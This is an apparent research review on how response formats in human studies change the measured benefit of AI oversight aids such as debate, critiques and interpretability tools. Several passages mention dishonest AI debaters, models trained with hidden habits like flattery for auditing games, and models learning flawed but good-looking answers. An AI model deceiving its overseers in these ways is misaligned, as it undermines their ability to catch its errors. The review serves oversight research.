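# How response format in human studies changes the measured usefulness of AI oversight aids

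## How studies test whether an oversight aid helps people

An oversight aid is anything given to people to help them judge an AI system's output or behaviour, such as an explanation, a critique, a debate between two systems, or a tool for inspecting a model's internals. To test whether an aid works, researchers ask people to judge AI outputs with and without it, and compare how often they judge correctly. Depending on the study, participants pick one of two options, write their own answer, or give a rating from 1 to 7, and this response format affects how useful the aid appears.

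In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a participant called the judge had to say whether a character named Paul is in Tangier looking for a source of protein or scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists. The judge could not read the story. Judges without help see only the question and the two answers, but this judge first read a debate in which two AI systems argued for opposing answers. Both quoted from the story, and software marked the quotes that matched it word for word. Paul is looking for protein, and the man he is talking to is scouting for tourists. But the quotes did not show who was speaking, each debater attributed a different line to Paul, and the judge chose the tourist answer with 55% confidence.

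### Why people need help to judge AI output

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce more outputs like those that scored well. This depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) predicted in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to do this reliably. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might learn from careless evaluation to give answers that look good but contain systematic flaws.

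Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, single out two biases that can mislead evaluators, in addition to their lack of knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An evaluator who has seen the model's answer and thinks the model is usually right is at risk of both. In principle, people could learn from experience which systems to trust, but only if they find out when a system was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, note that such feedback may not be available in many domains.

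### Four kinds of aid

An explanation describes the reasoning behind a system's decision or prediction, roughly as Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) define the output of an explainable system in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*. An explanation of a refused loan, for example, might list the facts about the applicant that counted most. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations are useful because developers cannot fully specify properties such as safety or fairness in advance, and a person who can see the reasoning has a chance to check it for those properties.

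In a debate, two AI systems (or two people standing in for them) argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's false claims. This works if, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) puts it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers often assign that answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time. They use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, since it imitates a bad case of RLHF in which the judge hears from only one expert, who may be dishonest.

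A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of computer code. The person still has to check whether the flaw is real, because critics also report flaws that do not exist.

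*Pando* (2026) describes the aim of interpretability as revealing how models compute their outputs by inspecting their internal representations. Interpretability tools are attractive because they might work even when a model's account of itself is false. Researchers commonly test these tools with an auditing game. They train a model to have a hidden habit, such as flattery, and then see whether an auditor identifies the habit more often with the tool than without it. In *AuditBench* (2026), the auditor is an AI agent, so the study measures how useful the tool is to a model standing in for a person.

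### The design of a usefulness study

The basic design has two conditions. In the aid condition participants judge with the aid, and in the comparison condition they judge without it or with something else in its place. The researchers know the right answer to every question and can therefore score both conditions. The measured gain is the difference:

measured gain = score with the aid − score in the comparison condition

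If people judge 70 answers out of 100 correctly with an aid and 60 without it, the measured gain is 10 percentage points.

How useful an oversight aid appears depends largely on what it is compared with. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used several comparisons, with AI models as the judges. One judge saw only the question and the options. Another also saw the full source text, which gives a rough upper limit on the score. A third heard from a consultant. A judge who heard a debate could score higher than the one who heard the consultant but lower than the one who read the text, so a claim that debate helps needs to specify the comparison.

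Other researchers compare each person's answers with and without the aid. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, including people who started out right and were talked out of it.

An aid often has several parts, and a single comparison cannot show which part caused the effect. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added the parts in stages in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Judges saw a passage alone, the passage with selected snippets, or the passage with the snippets and an argument for each answer. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the arguments. *Pando* applies the same principle to interpretability tools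 by giving auditors the same record of the model's questions and answers whether or not they have the tool.

Another baseline is the score of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. If the AI is a consultant assigned an answer at random, this judge will score about 50%. Recchia and colleagues instead used questions that their model answered correctly 75% of the time, so this judge would score 75% without detecting a single error. They therefore compared people's aided accuracy with both their unaided accuracy and the model's own accuracy. This seems the right standard for oversight, because a supervisor who only repeats the system's answer adds nothing to it.

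### Known answers and handicapped judges

Oversight aids are meant for questions that nobody can answer, but researchers test them on questions with known answers because they could not otherwise distinguish an aid that improves judgement from one that merely persuades. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. (Scalable oversight is the task of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.) Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than a typical participant but less capable than an expert. Participants do the task with the model's help and without the expert, who only marks the work at the end. In practice, an answer key usually replaces the expert.

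An aid can't help people who can already answer without it, so participants must lack something they need to answer. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, gave the story to the debaters but not to the judge. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge was little help. Bowman and colleagues let participants see the story for only five minutes. Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about. For open-ended work on code, which had no answer key, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs so that there was a known flaw to look for.

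These handicaps are artificial. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text creates only an information gap, while future systems are likely to exceed people in reasoning and other skills too. McAleese and colleagues call the unread-story task a "toy setting", though they consider it invaluable for early research. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly warns that in auditing games, a tool that succeeds with implanted habits may not succeed with habits that arise naturally. Researchers can still compare two conditions that share the same handicap, but the artificial setup limits how far they can extend the result to the supervision of real systems.

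Many of these studies use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about English texts. The texts average about 5,000 words or word-pieces, and most are fiction from the online library Project Gutenberg. The question writers read each text in full, and other readers with no time limit then confirmed that every question had a single best answer. About half of the questions form a hard subset, which most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text.

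Researchers who study debate usually cut the four options down to two, one for each debater, and choose which wrong option (the distractor) to keep. Michael and colleagues kept the one that readers of the full story had most often named as the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues, who worked with many datasets, generally picked a wrong option at random. Two-option tasks may therefore differ in difficulty from one study to another.

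### Response formats

One of the easier QuALITY questions is "What is Russell's greatest fear?", and the right answer is being lost and alone. The table shows this question in each of the main formats.

| Format | What the participant sees | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Is Russell's greatest fear being lost and alone, or losing his mind? | Right or wrong |
| Many options | Is it being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever? | Right or wrong |
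| Free response | What is Russell's greatest fear? Write your answer. | Whether a grader accepts the answer |
| Rating | An AI system answered "losing his mind". How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | The number |
| Ranking | Put these four answers in order, best first. | The place of the right answer |
| Confidence | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that he most fears being lost and alone? | The probability on the right answer |
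| Abstention | Is it being lost and alone, losing his mind, or would you rather not answer? | Right, wrong or no answer |
| Time limit | You have 90 seconds with the story. Is it being lost and alone, or losing his mind? | Right or wrong at the deadline |

Many studies combine several of these. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges picked one of two statements and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In Parrish and colleagues' study, judges picked one of two answers and had 90 seconds with the passage. Both are forced choices, in which participants cannot decline to pick an option. Fixed options are popular partly because they are convenient. Pang and colleagues chose them because the standard automatic measures do not reliably distinguish good written answers from poor ones.

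The judge in the Tangier case shows how much a format can hide. A forced choice records that judgement as wrong, exactly as it would record the answer of someone who was certain about the tourists. Michael and colleagues asked instead for probabilities and scored them with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Apart from the small charge for length, this is a proper scoring rule: judges get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A judge who puts 45% on the right answer scores about −1.15 before that charge, barely worse than the −1 for an even split. A judge who puts only 5% on it scores about −4.3. With an option to abstain, the hesitant judge might not have answered at all, and the error would have disappeared from the record.

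Participants may rate or rank either the AI's answers or the aid itself. Researchers can check ratings of answers against the known truth, but participants often rate the aid instead. McAleese and colleagues showed programmers four critiques of the same code and had them rate each from 1 to 7 on features such as comprehensiveness and overall helpfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a test in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. Such responses measure people's opinion of an aid, which may be high even if the aid does not improve their judgement.

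Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe forward simulation, in which a person predicts a model's output on a given input. A prediction counts as right if it matches the output, even when the output is false, so a participant could score perfectly without being able to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

### Scores and conclusions

Changing the response format nearly always changes the scores. Random guessing gets half of two-option questions right but only a quarter of four-option questions, so accuracy tends to be lower with four options, with or without an aid. This doesn't change the conclusion that the aid helps if people still score higher with it than without it.

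Changing the response format can also change the conclusion about an aid (that it helps, does nothing or misleads, or that it beats another aid), and not only the scores. Suppose a debate convinces a reader that Russell is not afraid of losing his mind, but says little about what he does fear. If the only options are losing his mind and being lost and alone, the reader will answer correctly, and the debate will look useful. If the same reader had to write down Russell's greatest fear without seeing any options, they might do no better than someone who had seen no debate. A researcher who used only one of these formats could not discover that the results disagree. The problem is therefore to find out when a change of format alters the conclusion.

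## What guessing and elimination do to a measured gain

A participant who picks the right option may have known the answer, ruled out some of the other options, or guessed. Exam designers face the same problem, and Şenel and colleagues (2015) trace the usual correction for guessing to work by Thurstone in 1919 and Holzinger in 1924. The same mathematics applies to studies of oversight aids, where it predicts how much a measured gain will shrink when a study offers fewer options and explains how an aid can raise scores without identifying the right answer.

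### The know-or-guess model

In the simplest model, participants know the answer to a share p of the questions and guess at random on the rest. With k options, one guess in k succeeds, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k

Solving this for p gives the correction for guessing:

p = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1)

The result is a chance-corrected score, which is 0 for random answering and 1 for perfect answering. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the version that examiners use, R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options. Someone who guesses among five options gets about one right for every four wrong, so the formula subtracts one point for every four wrong answers to remove the likely lucky guess. In Frary's example, a student who answers 25 questions right and 12 wrong, and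 leaves 13 blank, loses 3 points for the wrong answers and scores 22. If nobody leaves a blank, dividing this score by the number of questions gives the same p as the formula above.

Suppose an aid raises the share of questions that people know from 20% to 40%. In free response, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, accuracy also rises from 20% to 40%. With two options, people without the aid know 20% of the answers and guess correctly on half of the other 80%, so they score 60%. With the aid, they know 40% and guess correctly on half of the other 60%, so they score 70%. The measured gain is only 10 points, because people would have guessed half of the newly known answers correctly anyway.

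| Response format | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Measured gain | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 353 |
| Four options | 40% | 55% | 15 points | 170 |
| Eight options | 30% | 47.5% | 17.5 points | 118 |
| Free response | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 79 |

With k answer options, the measured gain is generally the gain in knowledge multiplied by (1 − 1/k). A 10-point gain with two options and a 15-point gain with four may therefore come from equally useful aids, so anyone comparing the two studies should correct the scores first. Within a single study, the correction cannot change the conclusion. Frary points out that if nobody leaves a blank, corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw scores, so everyone keeps the same rank. An aid that raises raw accuracy therefore raises the corrected score too.

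### How many answers a study needs

The last column of the table gives the number of answers that researchers need in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the aid's effect at the 5% significance level. It comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₂ − a₁)²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies without and with the aid, 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.10², or about 353, with two options, and 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.20², or about 79, in free response.

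The two-option study needs 4.5 times as many answers, mainly because its gain is half as large and the formula squares the gain. The aid doubles what people know, but with only 79 answers per condition, researchers would detect its effect four times in five with free response and only about one time in four with two options. Correcting for guessing doesn't restore the lost power, because it doubles both the two-option gain, from 10 to 20 points, and the random error in that gain.

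Examiners face a similar loss when they don't correct scores for guessing. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, found that omitting the correction usually made a test only slightly less valid, as measured by correlations, but the number of extra questions needed to make up the loss was not necessarily small.

These sample sizes are too small because the formula assumes that all answers are independent, while answers from the same person tend to be similar. If each participant answers 10 questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, researchers must multiply each figure by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Free response also takes longer to collect and grade, and it would lose its advantage over two-option questions if each answer took 4.5 times as long. Adding options to a multiple-choice question helps only if the new distractors are plausible, because a participant who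 can rule out six of eight options is guessing between the remaining two.

### Aids that only rule out wrong options

Under the know-or-guess model, a two-option study is inefficient but still gets the direction of an aid's effect right. Elimination is a bigger problem. Suppose people know nothing about a set of four-option questions, and an aid lets them rule out two of the three wrong options on each. Their accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, and their chance-corrected score rises from 0 to (4 × 0.5 − 1)/3, or 33%, as if the aid had taught them a third of the answers. In free response the same aid would add nothing, because nobody has learned the right answers.

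The illusory gain grows if researchers cut the questions down to two options, as many debate researchers do. If they keep the right answer and one distractor chosen at random, the aid will discredit that distractor two times in three, and participants will answer correctly. The rest of the time they will guess. Their accuracy will be 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%, which is 67% after correcting for chance. The corrected gain from this aid is therefore 67 points with two options, compared with 33 with four and zero in free response. The raw gain also rises, from 25 points with four options to 33 with two, whereas having fewer options shrinks the raw gain from an aid that adds knowledge.

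Readers cannot tell from the two-option result alone which kind of aid produced it. A rise from 50% to 83% could mean that people learned two-thirds of the answers or none of them.

Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer for this reason. In one of his examples, a student who doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions rules out one wrong option on each and guesses among the other three. On average the student gets 5 right and 10 wrong, and keeps 1⅔ points after the correction. Frary therefore warns that a corrected score does not estimate how well someone would do on a fill-in-the-blank test. People can also recognise answers they could not produce, such as the right spelling of a difficult word. Frary saw no theoretical basis for predicting how much this raises scores, and concluded that only experiments could measure it.

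Whether elimination counts as real help depends on what the supervisor has to do. Learning that an AI system's answer is wrong helps a supervisor who must approve or reject it, even if they never find out the right answer, but it doesn't help one who must supply the right answer. A two-option test is a fair imitation of oversight if the supervisor will face two candidate answers and can be confident that one is correct, but most supervisors have no such guarantee.

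### Where the correction fails

The elimination example breaks the assumption that people who don't know an answer guess at random among all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". A more general model replaces 1/k with g, the chance that someone who does not know the answer will pick it anyway:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)g

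The correction gives the right result only if g equals 1/k, and partial knowledge makes g larger. A demonstration test that Frary wrote for teachers asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and offers Cape Town as a deliberately obvious wrong choice. A student who has never heard of Ouagadougou can still rule out Cape Town and guess among the other three options, so g is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

Attractive distractors make g smaller. Suppose people know the answers to 20% of a set of two-option questions, but on the rest the distractor is so tempting that they pick the right option only a quarter of the time. Their accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%, which is below chance. The correction then gives them a score of −20%, although they know 20% of the answers. Such questions are common in oversight research because researchers want tasks on which people need help, and some, like Michael and colleagues,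 deliberately keep the strongest distractor.

An aid can change g as well as p, and this can reverse the sign of a measured gain. Suppose a debate raises p, the share of people who know the answer, from 20% to 40%. But the dishonest debater also makes the wrong option more convincing, which lowers g, the rate at which people who don't know the answer pick the right option, from 50% to 30%. Two-option accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, and the debate appears slightly harmful. In free response, accuracy would rise from 20% to 40%, because the people who were misled would have answered wrongly anyway.

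Some participants can find the right option from the way a question is written, perhaps because that option is longer or more carefully qualified than the others. Psychologists call this skill test-wiseness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the classic reasons why a test may be easier for people who lack the skill it is meant to measure. Test-wiseness raises unaided scores, which leaves less room for the aid to improve them. Researchers can check for it by giving some judges only the question and the options, as Kenton and colleagues did. If those judges score 60% on two-option questions, 60% is a better baseline than 50%, although it also includes what the judges already knew about the subject.

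People also differ in how willing they are to guess. Suppose two people each know the answers to 20 of 100 two-option questions. If one guesses on the rest and the other leaves them blank, the guesser gets about 60 right in total and the other gets 20. Formula scoring corrects for this difference by subtracting a point here for each wrong answer, so the guesser loses about 40 points and both finish with about 20. It works less well if the cautious person has partial knowledge and could have done better than chance on the blanks. Lord's case for formula scoring depended on people leaving a question blank only when their guess would be completely random.

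The evidence on this condition is mixed. Frary describes an experiment in which he and Cross found that people did better than chance when they returned to questions they had left blank, and that the points they gained were related to their personality. Angoff and Schrader found no reason to expect better-than-chance results, but Albanese reanalysed their data and disagreed about one phase of the study. Guessing may also lower the scores of people with false beliefs, because a person who wrongly eliminates the right answer will always lose by guessing among the others. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) showed mathematically that extra guessing makes no difference to the expected score in some cases and lowers it in others.

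If participants in an oversight study can skip questions, a reassuring explanation could raise the number of right answers by making people more willing to guess, without adding any knowledge. Forced choice avoids this problem because everyone must answer, but studies that allow abstention have to account for it in their scoring.

### The guessing parameter in item response theory

Item response theory offers a more flexible treatment of guessing. It models the probability that a person with a given ability will answer a given question correctly. In the three-parameter model, this probability is

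P(θ) = c + (1 − c) × F(θ), where F(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates more able from less able people. The guessing parameter c is the success rate of people with very low ability. The formula has the same shape as the know-or-guess model, with F(θ) in place of p and c in place of 1/k. The advantage is that researchers estimate c from the answers instead of assuming it. Peh and colleagues note that the estimate often falls below the chance rate, as it would with attractive distractors.

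In this model, Peh and colleagues prove that guessing multiplies the statistical information a question gives about ability by 1 − c/P. This factor equals (1 − c)/(1 + c) when a person's ability matches the question's difficulty. A four-option question with c = 0.25 then keeps 60% of its information and a two-option question with c = 0.5 keeps a third, so a test would need three two-option questions to match one question that nobody could guess.

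Guessing loses more information when people know less. In the worked example, people know 20% of the answers without the aid and 40% with it. At the midpoint of 30%, accuracy on a two-option question is 65%, and the question keeps only 1 − 0.5/0.65, or 23%, of its information. The two-option format therefore needs 4.3 times as many answers as free response, close to the 4.5 times in the table.

Peh and colleagues developed this analysis for tests in which job candidates may use an AI assistant. A candidate who cannot do the work can paste the task into the assistant and submit its answer, so c becomes the success rate of the AI working alone. Similarly, someone who is supposed to check an AI can accept everything it says, which would score 75% in Recchia and colleagues' study. With c = 0.75, a question gives only a seventh as much information about people whose ability matches its difficulty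 as it would with c = 0. The number of options is a poor guide to the baseline in such a study, because people who are stuck can do better by accepting the AI's answer than by guessing.

Item response theory doesn't solve the elimination problem. An aid that discredits distractors raises the success rate of people who know nothing, which changes the guessing parameter c. If researchers estimate c from people without the aid and apply it to people with the aid, they will mistake elimination for greater ability. They could estimate c separately in each condition, but this requires many answers from people of low ability, and few oversight studies are large enough.

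### Signal detection theory

In the models so far, a person either knows something or doesn't, whereas signal detection theory starts from evidence that varies in strength. Suppose a participant sees one answer from an AI system and must accept or reject it. Right answers tend to seem more convincing than wrong ones, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The participant accepts any answer that seems convincing enough to pass some threshold.

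Two rates describe the results. H, the hit rate, is the share of right answers that the participant accepts. F is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept. To separate the participant's ability from their general willingness to accept, researchers convert each rate to a z-score, the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and calculate

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

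bias: criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative criterion means they lean towards accepting answers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example with a hit rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 31%, which makes d′ 2 and the criterion −0.5. If half the answers are right, someone with these rates is correct 81% of the time, but would be correct 84% of the time with the same d′ and no bias.

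A two-alternative task, in which participants see a right and a wrong answer side by side and choose one, is easier than a yes/no task, in which they judge one answer at a time. The two answers differ on average by d′ in how convincing they seem, while each answer in a yes/no task is on average only d′/2 from the neutral threshold. Comparing two answers also combines the random variation in both, but this multiplies the spread by only √2, while the distance doubles. The expected accuracy is therefore Φ(d′/√2) with two alternatives and Φ(d′/2) for an unbiased person in a yes/no task, where Φ converts a z-score into a proportion.

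| Sensitivity (d′) | Accuracy judging one answer at a time, without bias | Accuracy choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

Both tasks have a chance level of 50%, so correcting for guessing doesn't remove the difference between them. Real differences may be larger than the formulas predict. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* describes a perception experiment with signals of matched intensity, in which people were right 85% of the time when choosing between two possibilities and 67% of the time when saying whether a signal was present. Given 67% on the second task, the formulas predict only 73% on the first, so the tasks probably differed in more than the form of the answer.

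Stanislaw and Todorov explain an important advantage of having people choose between two alternatives, which is that accuracy depends only on sensitivity if people don't prefer one position over the other. In a yes/no task, accuracy also depends on bias, so an aid may change the score just by making people more or less trusting.

A person with a d′ of 1 and no bias accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. If an aid makes them more trusting and moves their criterion to −0.5 without improving their sensitivity, they accept 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. When half of the AI's answers are right, their accuracy falls slightly, from 69% to 67%. When three-quarters are right, it rises from 69% to 76%. In that second case, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the aid helped, even though the person now misses 50% of the AI's errors instead of 31%.

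Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight because it separates how well people detect errors from how readily they report them. They treat an error as the signal, which reverses the sign of the bias but leaves d′ unchanged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that supervisors may fail because the relevant cues were unavailable, because they didn't notice the cues, or because their beliefs and the downsides of intervening affected how they interpreted the cues. An aid that supplies evidence won't help much if people already have that evidence but are reluctant to act on it.

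In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether different forms of AI assistance affect sensitivity or bias. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Some participants had no AI assistance, and some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further material. Others could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′.

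People without assistance were cautious about saying a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16. A recommendation lowered this by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say yes. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. More knowledgeable participants had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Each participant judged only 20 sets of words, so the study could have missed modest differences in sensitivity. Even so, a researcher who compared only accuracy would have found no effect, even though the assistance changed the kinds of errors people made.

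The same problem arises in research on misinformation. Some psychologists use an online game, *Bad News*, to train people to recognise false stories. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) warns that response bias alone could make the game appear beneficial with some sets of true and false tweets. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game improved people's ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

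The signal detection measure d′ is independent of bias only if the evidence for right and wrong answers follows normal distributions with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers need graded ratings, not just yes/no answers, to check this. If the spreads differ, an aid that only makes people more trusting may appear to change their sensitivity.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers sometimes report Cohen's kappa, which resembles the correction for guessing but defines chance differently. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters:

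kappa = (agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

In kappa, expected agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. If it were always 1/k, kappa would be another form of the correction for guessing. To measure a participant's accuracy, researchers can treat the answer key as the other rater.

A participant who accepts all 100 answers from an AI system that is right 75 times has an accuracy of 75%. Correcting for guessing between two options lowers this to 50%. For kappa, expected agreement is also 75%, because someone who accepts everything will agree with the key that often whether or not they read the answers. Their kappa is therefore 0, which better describes a supervisor who caught none of the 25 errors.

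Kappa still depends partly on bias. When three-quarters of the AI's answers are right, kappa for the person who became more trusting rises from 0.32 to 0.34, while d′ stays at 1. The chance-corrected score rises much more, from 38% to 51%. Kappa also changes with the share of the AI's answers that are right. The same unbiased person would have a kappa of 0.38 if half of the answers were right, so kappas from studies with different error rates are not directly comparable.

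### Ceiling effects

No aid can raise accuracy above 100%, and the room for improvement depends on the format. Peh and colleagues define headroom as the gap between a perfect score and the score someone could get with no skill. A two-option question has 50 percentage points of headroom, and a four-option question has 75. If participants are checking an AI that is right 75% of the time, they can score 75% by accepting every answer, which leaves 25 points of headroom.

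A ceiling effect can reverse which of two formats shows the larger gain. According to the signal detection table, raising d′ from 0 to 1 adds 26 points when people choose between two answers and 19 when they judge one at a time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 6 points when they choose between two and 9 when they judge one at a time. Researchers who want a sensitive test therefore need to know roughly how well people will do before choosing a format.

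Ceilings are especially misleading when researchers compare two aids. Suppose one aid convinces people that the distractor in a two-option question is wrong, while another also gives the right answer and explains it. Both groups will score 100%, so the aids will look equally good. In free response, the first group might score close to zero and the second close to 100%.

Signal detection measures also have a ceiling in practice, because a rate of 0% or 100% has an infinite z-score. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common remedy, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false positives, and 1 to the number of questions of each type. A participant who judges five right and five wrong answers perfectly then gets a d′ of 2.8, compared with 4.7 for a perfect score on 50 of each. In a short study, an aid that makes good judges perfect may therefore appear to have only a small effect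 on sensitivity, and researchers would need more questions, or harder ones, to measure the full effect.

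## Experiments that change only the response format

The most direct way to measure the effect of a response format is to ask the same questions in two formats and keep everything else the same. Educational researchers have often done this with exam questions. To learn whether the format changes how useful an oversight aid appears, researchers would also have to test each format with and without the aid, which makes four conditions.

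### Level shifts and interactions

People usually score higher when they can see the options. If the options add as many points with the aid as without it, the extra points cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other, and the measured gain is the same in both formats. This is a level shift. If the measured gain differs between the formats, there is an interaction:

interaction = measured gain with options − measured gain in free response

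The table gives hypothetical results for four aids. Each cell shows accuracy without the aid and then with it.

| What the aid does | Two options | Free response | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same number of points in both formats | 60% → 70% | 40% → 50% | 0 points |
| Adds knowledge | 60% → 70% | 20% → 40% | −10 points |
| Adds knowledge but makes the distractor more tempting | 60% → 58% | 20% → 40% | −22 points |
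| Only discredits the distractor | 60% → 70% | 20% → 20% | +10 points |

An aid that adds knowledge can interact with response format without changing the conclusion. It helps in both formats, and correcting for guessing removes the difference between the two gains. The conclusion does change if the aid makes the distractor more tempting or only discredits it.

Interactions are hard to detect because they combine the random errors of four scores. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer and N the total number of answers. A study with one format splits the answers into two groups of N/2, so the variance of the measured gain is

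σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

A study with two formats splits them into four groups of N/4, so the variance of the interaction is

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The variance is four times as large, so researchers need about four times as many answers in total to detect an interaction as large as the aid's main effect. If the interaction is only half as large as the main effect, they need about 16 times as many.

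For the aid that adds knowledge, detecting the 10-point interaction requires about 666 answers in each of the four conditions, based on extending the sample-size formula for two proportions to 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.24)/0.10². The total is about 2,670 answers, compared with 706 for the two-option study alone. The reversal in the third row is a 22-point interaction, so detecting it requires only about 143 answers per condition.

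Concluding that two formats give different results requires a test of the interaction, even when the gain is statistically significant in one format and not in the other. With 79 answers per condition, a researcher testing the aid that adds knowledge would get a significant gain in free response but not with two options about three times in five, although the aid teaches people the same amount in both formats. The interaction test would be significant only about one time in six.

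### Medical exam questions with and without options

Some of the clearest evidence on level shifts comes from UK medical schools. A single-best-answer question describes a patient and asks the student to pick the best diagnosis or next step from a list, usually of five. A very-short-answer question describes the same patient but asks the student to type the answer in a few words.

Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, tested 266 students on 15 case-based questions. The students first typed their answers and later chose from a list, and could not go back to change what they had typed. On every question, more students were right when they had a list.

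The size of the difference varied by question. When a patient might have diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, doctors should immediately test for ketones. Only 42 students typed this answer, but another 165 picked it from the list, which was 74% of those who had failed to type it. On a question about a blood disorder, 141 students typed the right answer and another 113 picked it, which was 90% of those who had failed to type it. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time.

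A larger 2019 study, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, had 1,417 student volunteers from 20 medical schools. They typed answers to 50 questions, then answered the same questions with five options each. Their average score was 21 percentage points higher with options. After typing a wrong answer, students picked the right option 42.7% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 48.6%).

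Educational researchers attribute much of this to cueing. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* defines cueing as answering from hints in the question or its options instead of knowledge of the subject. The 42.7% figure is the positive cue rate, which estimates g, the chance that someone who does not know an answer will pick it anyway. The usual correction for guessing assumes g is 20% with five options. A class that could produce half of the answers would score 71% at the observed rate, and the correction would lower this only to 64%.

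Cueing also reduces an aid's measured benefit more than guessing does. If an aid raised the share of answers that people can produce by 20 points and left g at 42.7%, the measured gain with five options would be about 11 points, compared with 16 under the guessing model.

Options can also prompt wrong answers. A student who would have typed the right test may instead choose a plausible alternative from the list. The 21-point difference is the gains minus these losses. This negative cueing may be more common in a debate study, where one side argues for the distractor, than in an ordinary exam.

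In both studies, the students typed their answers before they saw the options, so the options could not give the answers away. But this order also gave students a second attempt at each question, and some may have done better on it simply because they had thought about the question for longer. Researchers could avoid this by having each student answer each question only once, in a randomly chosen format.

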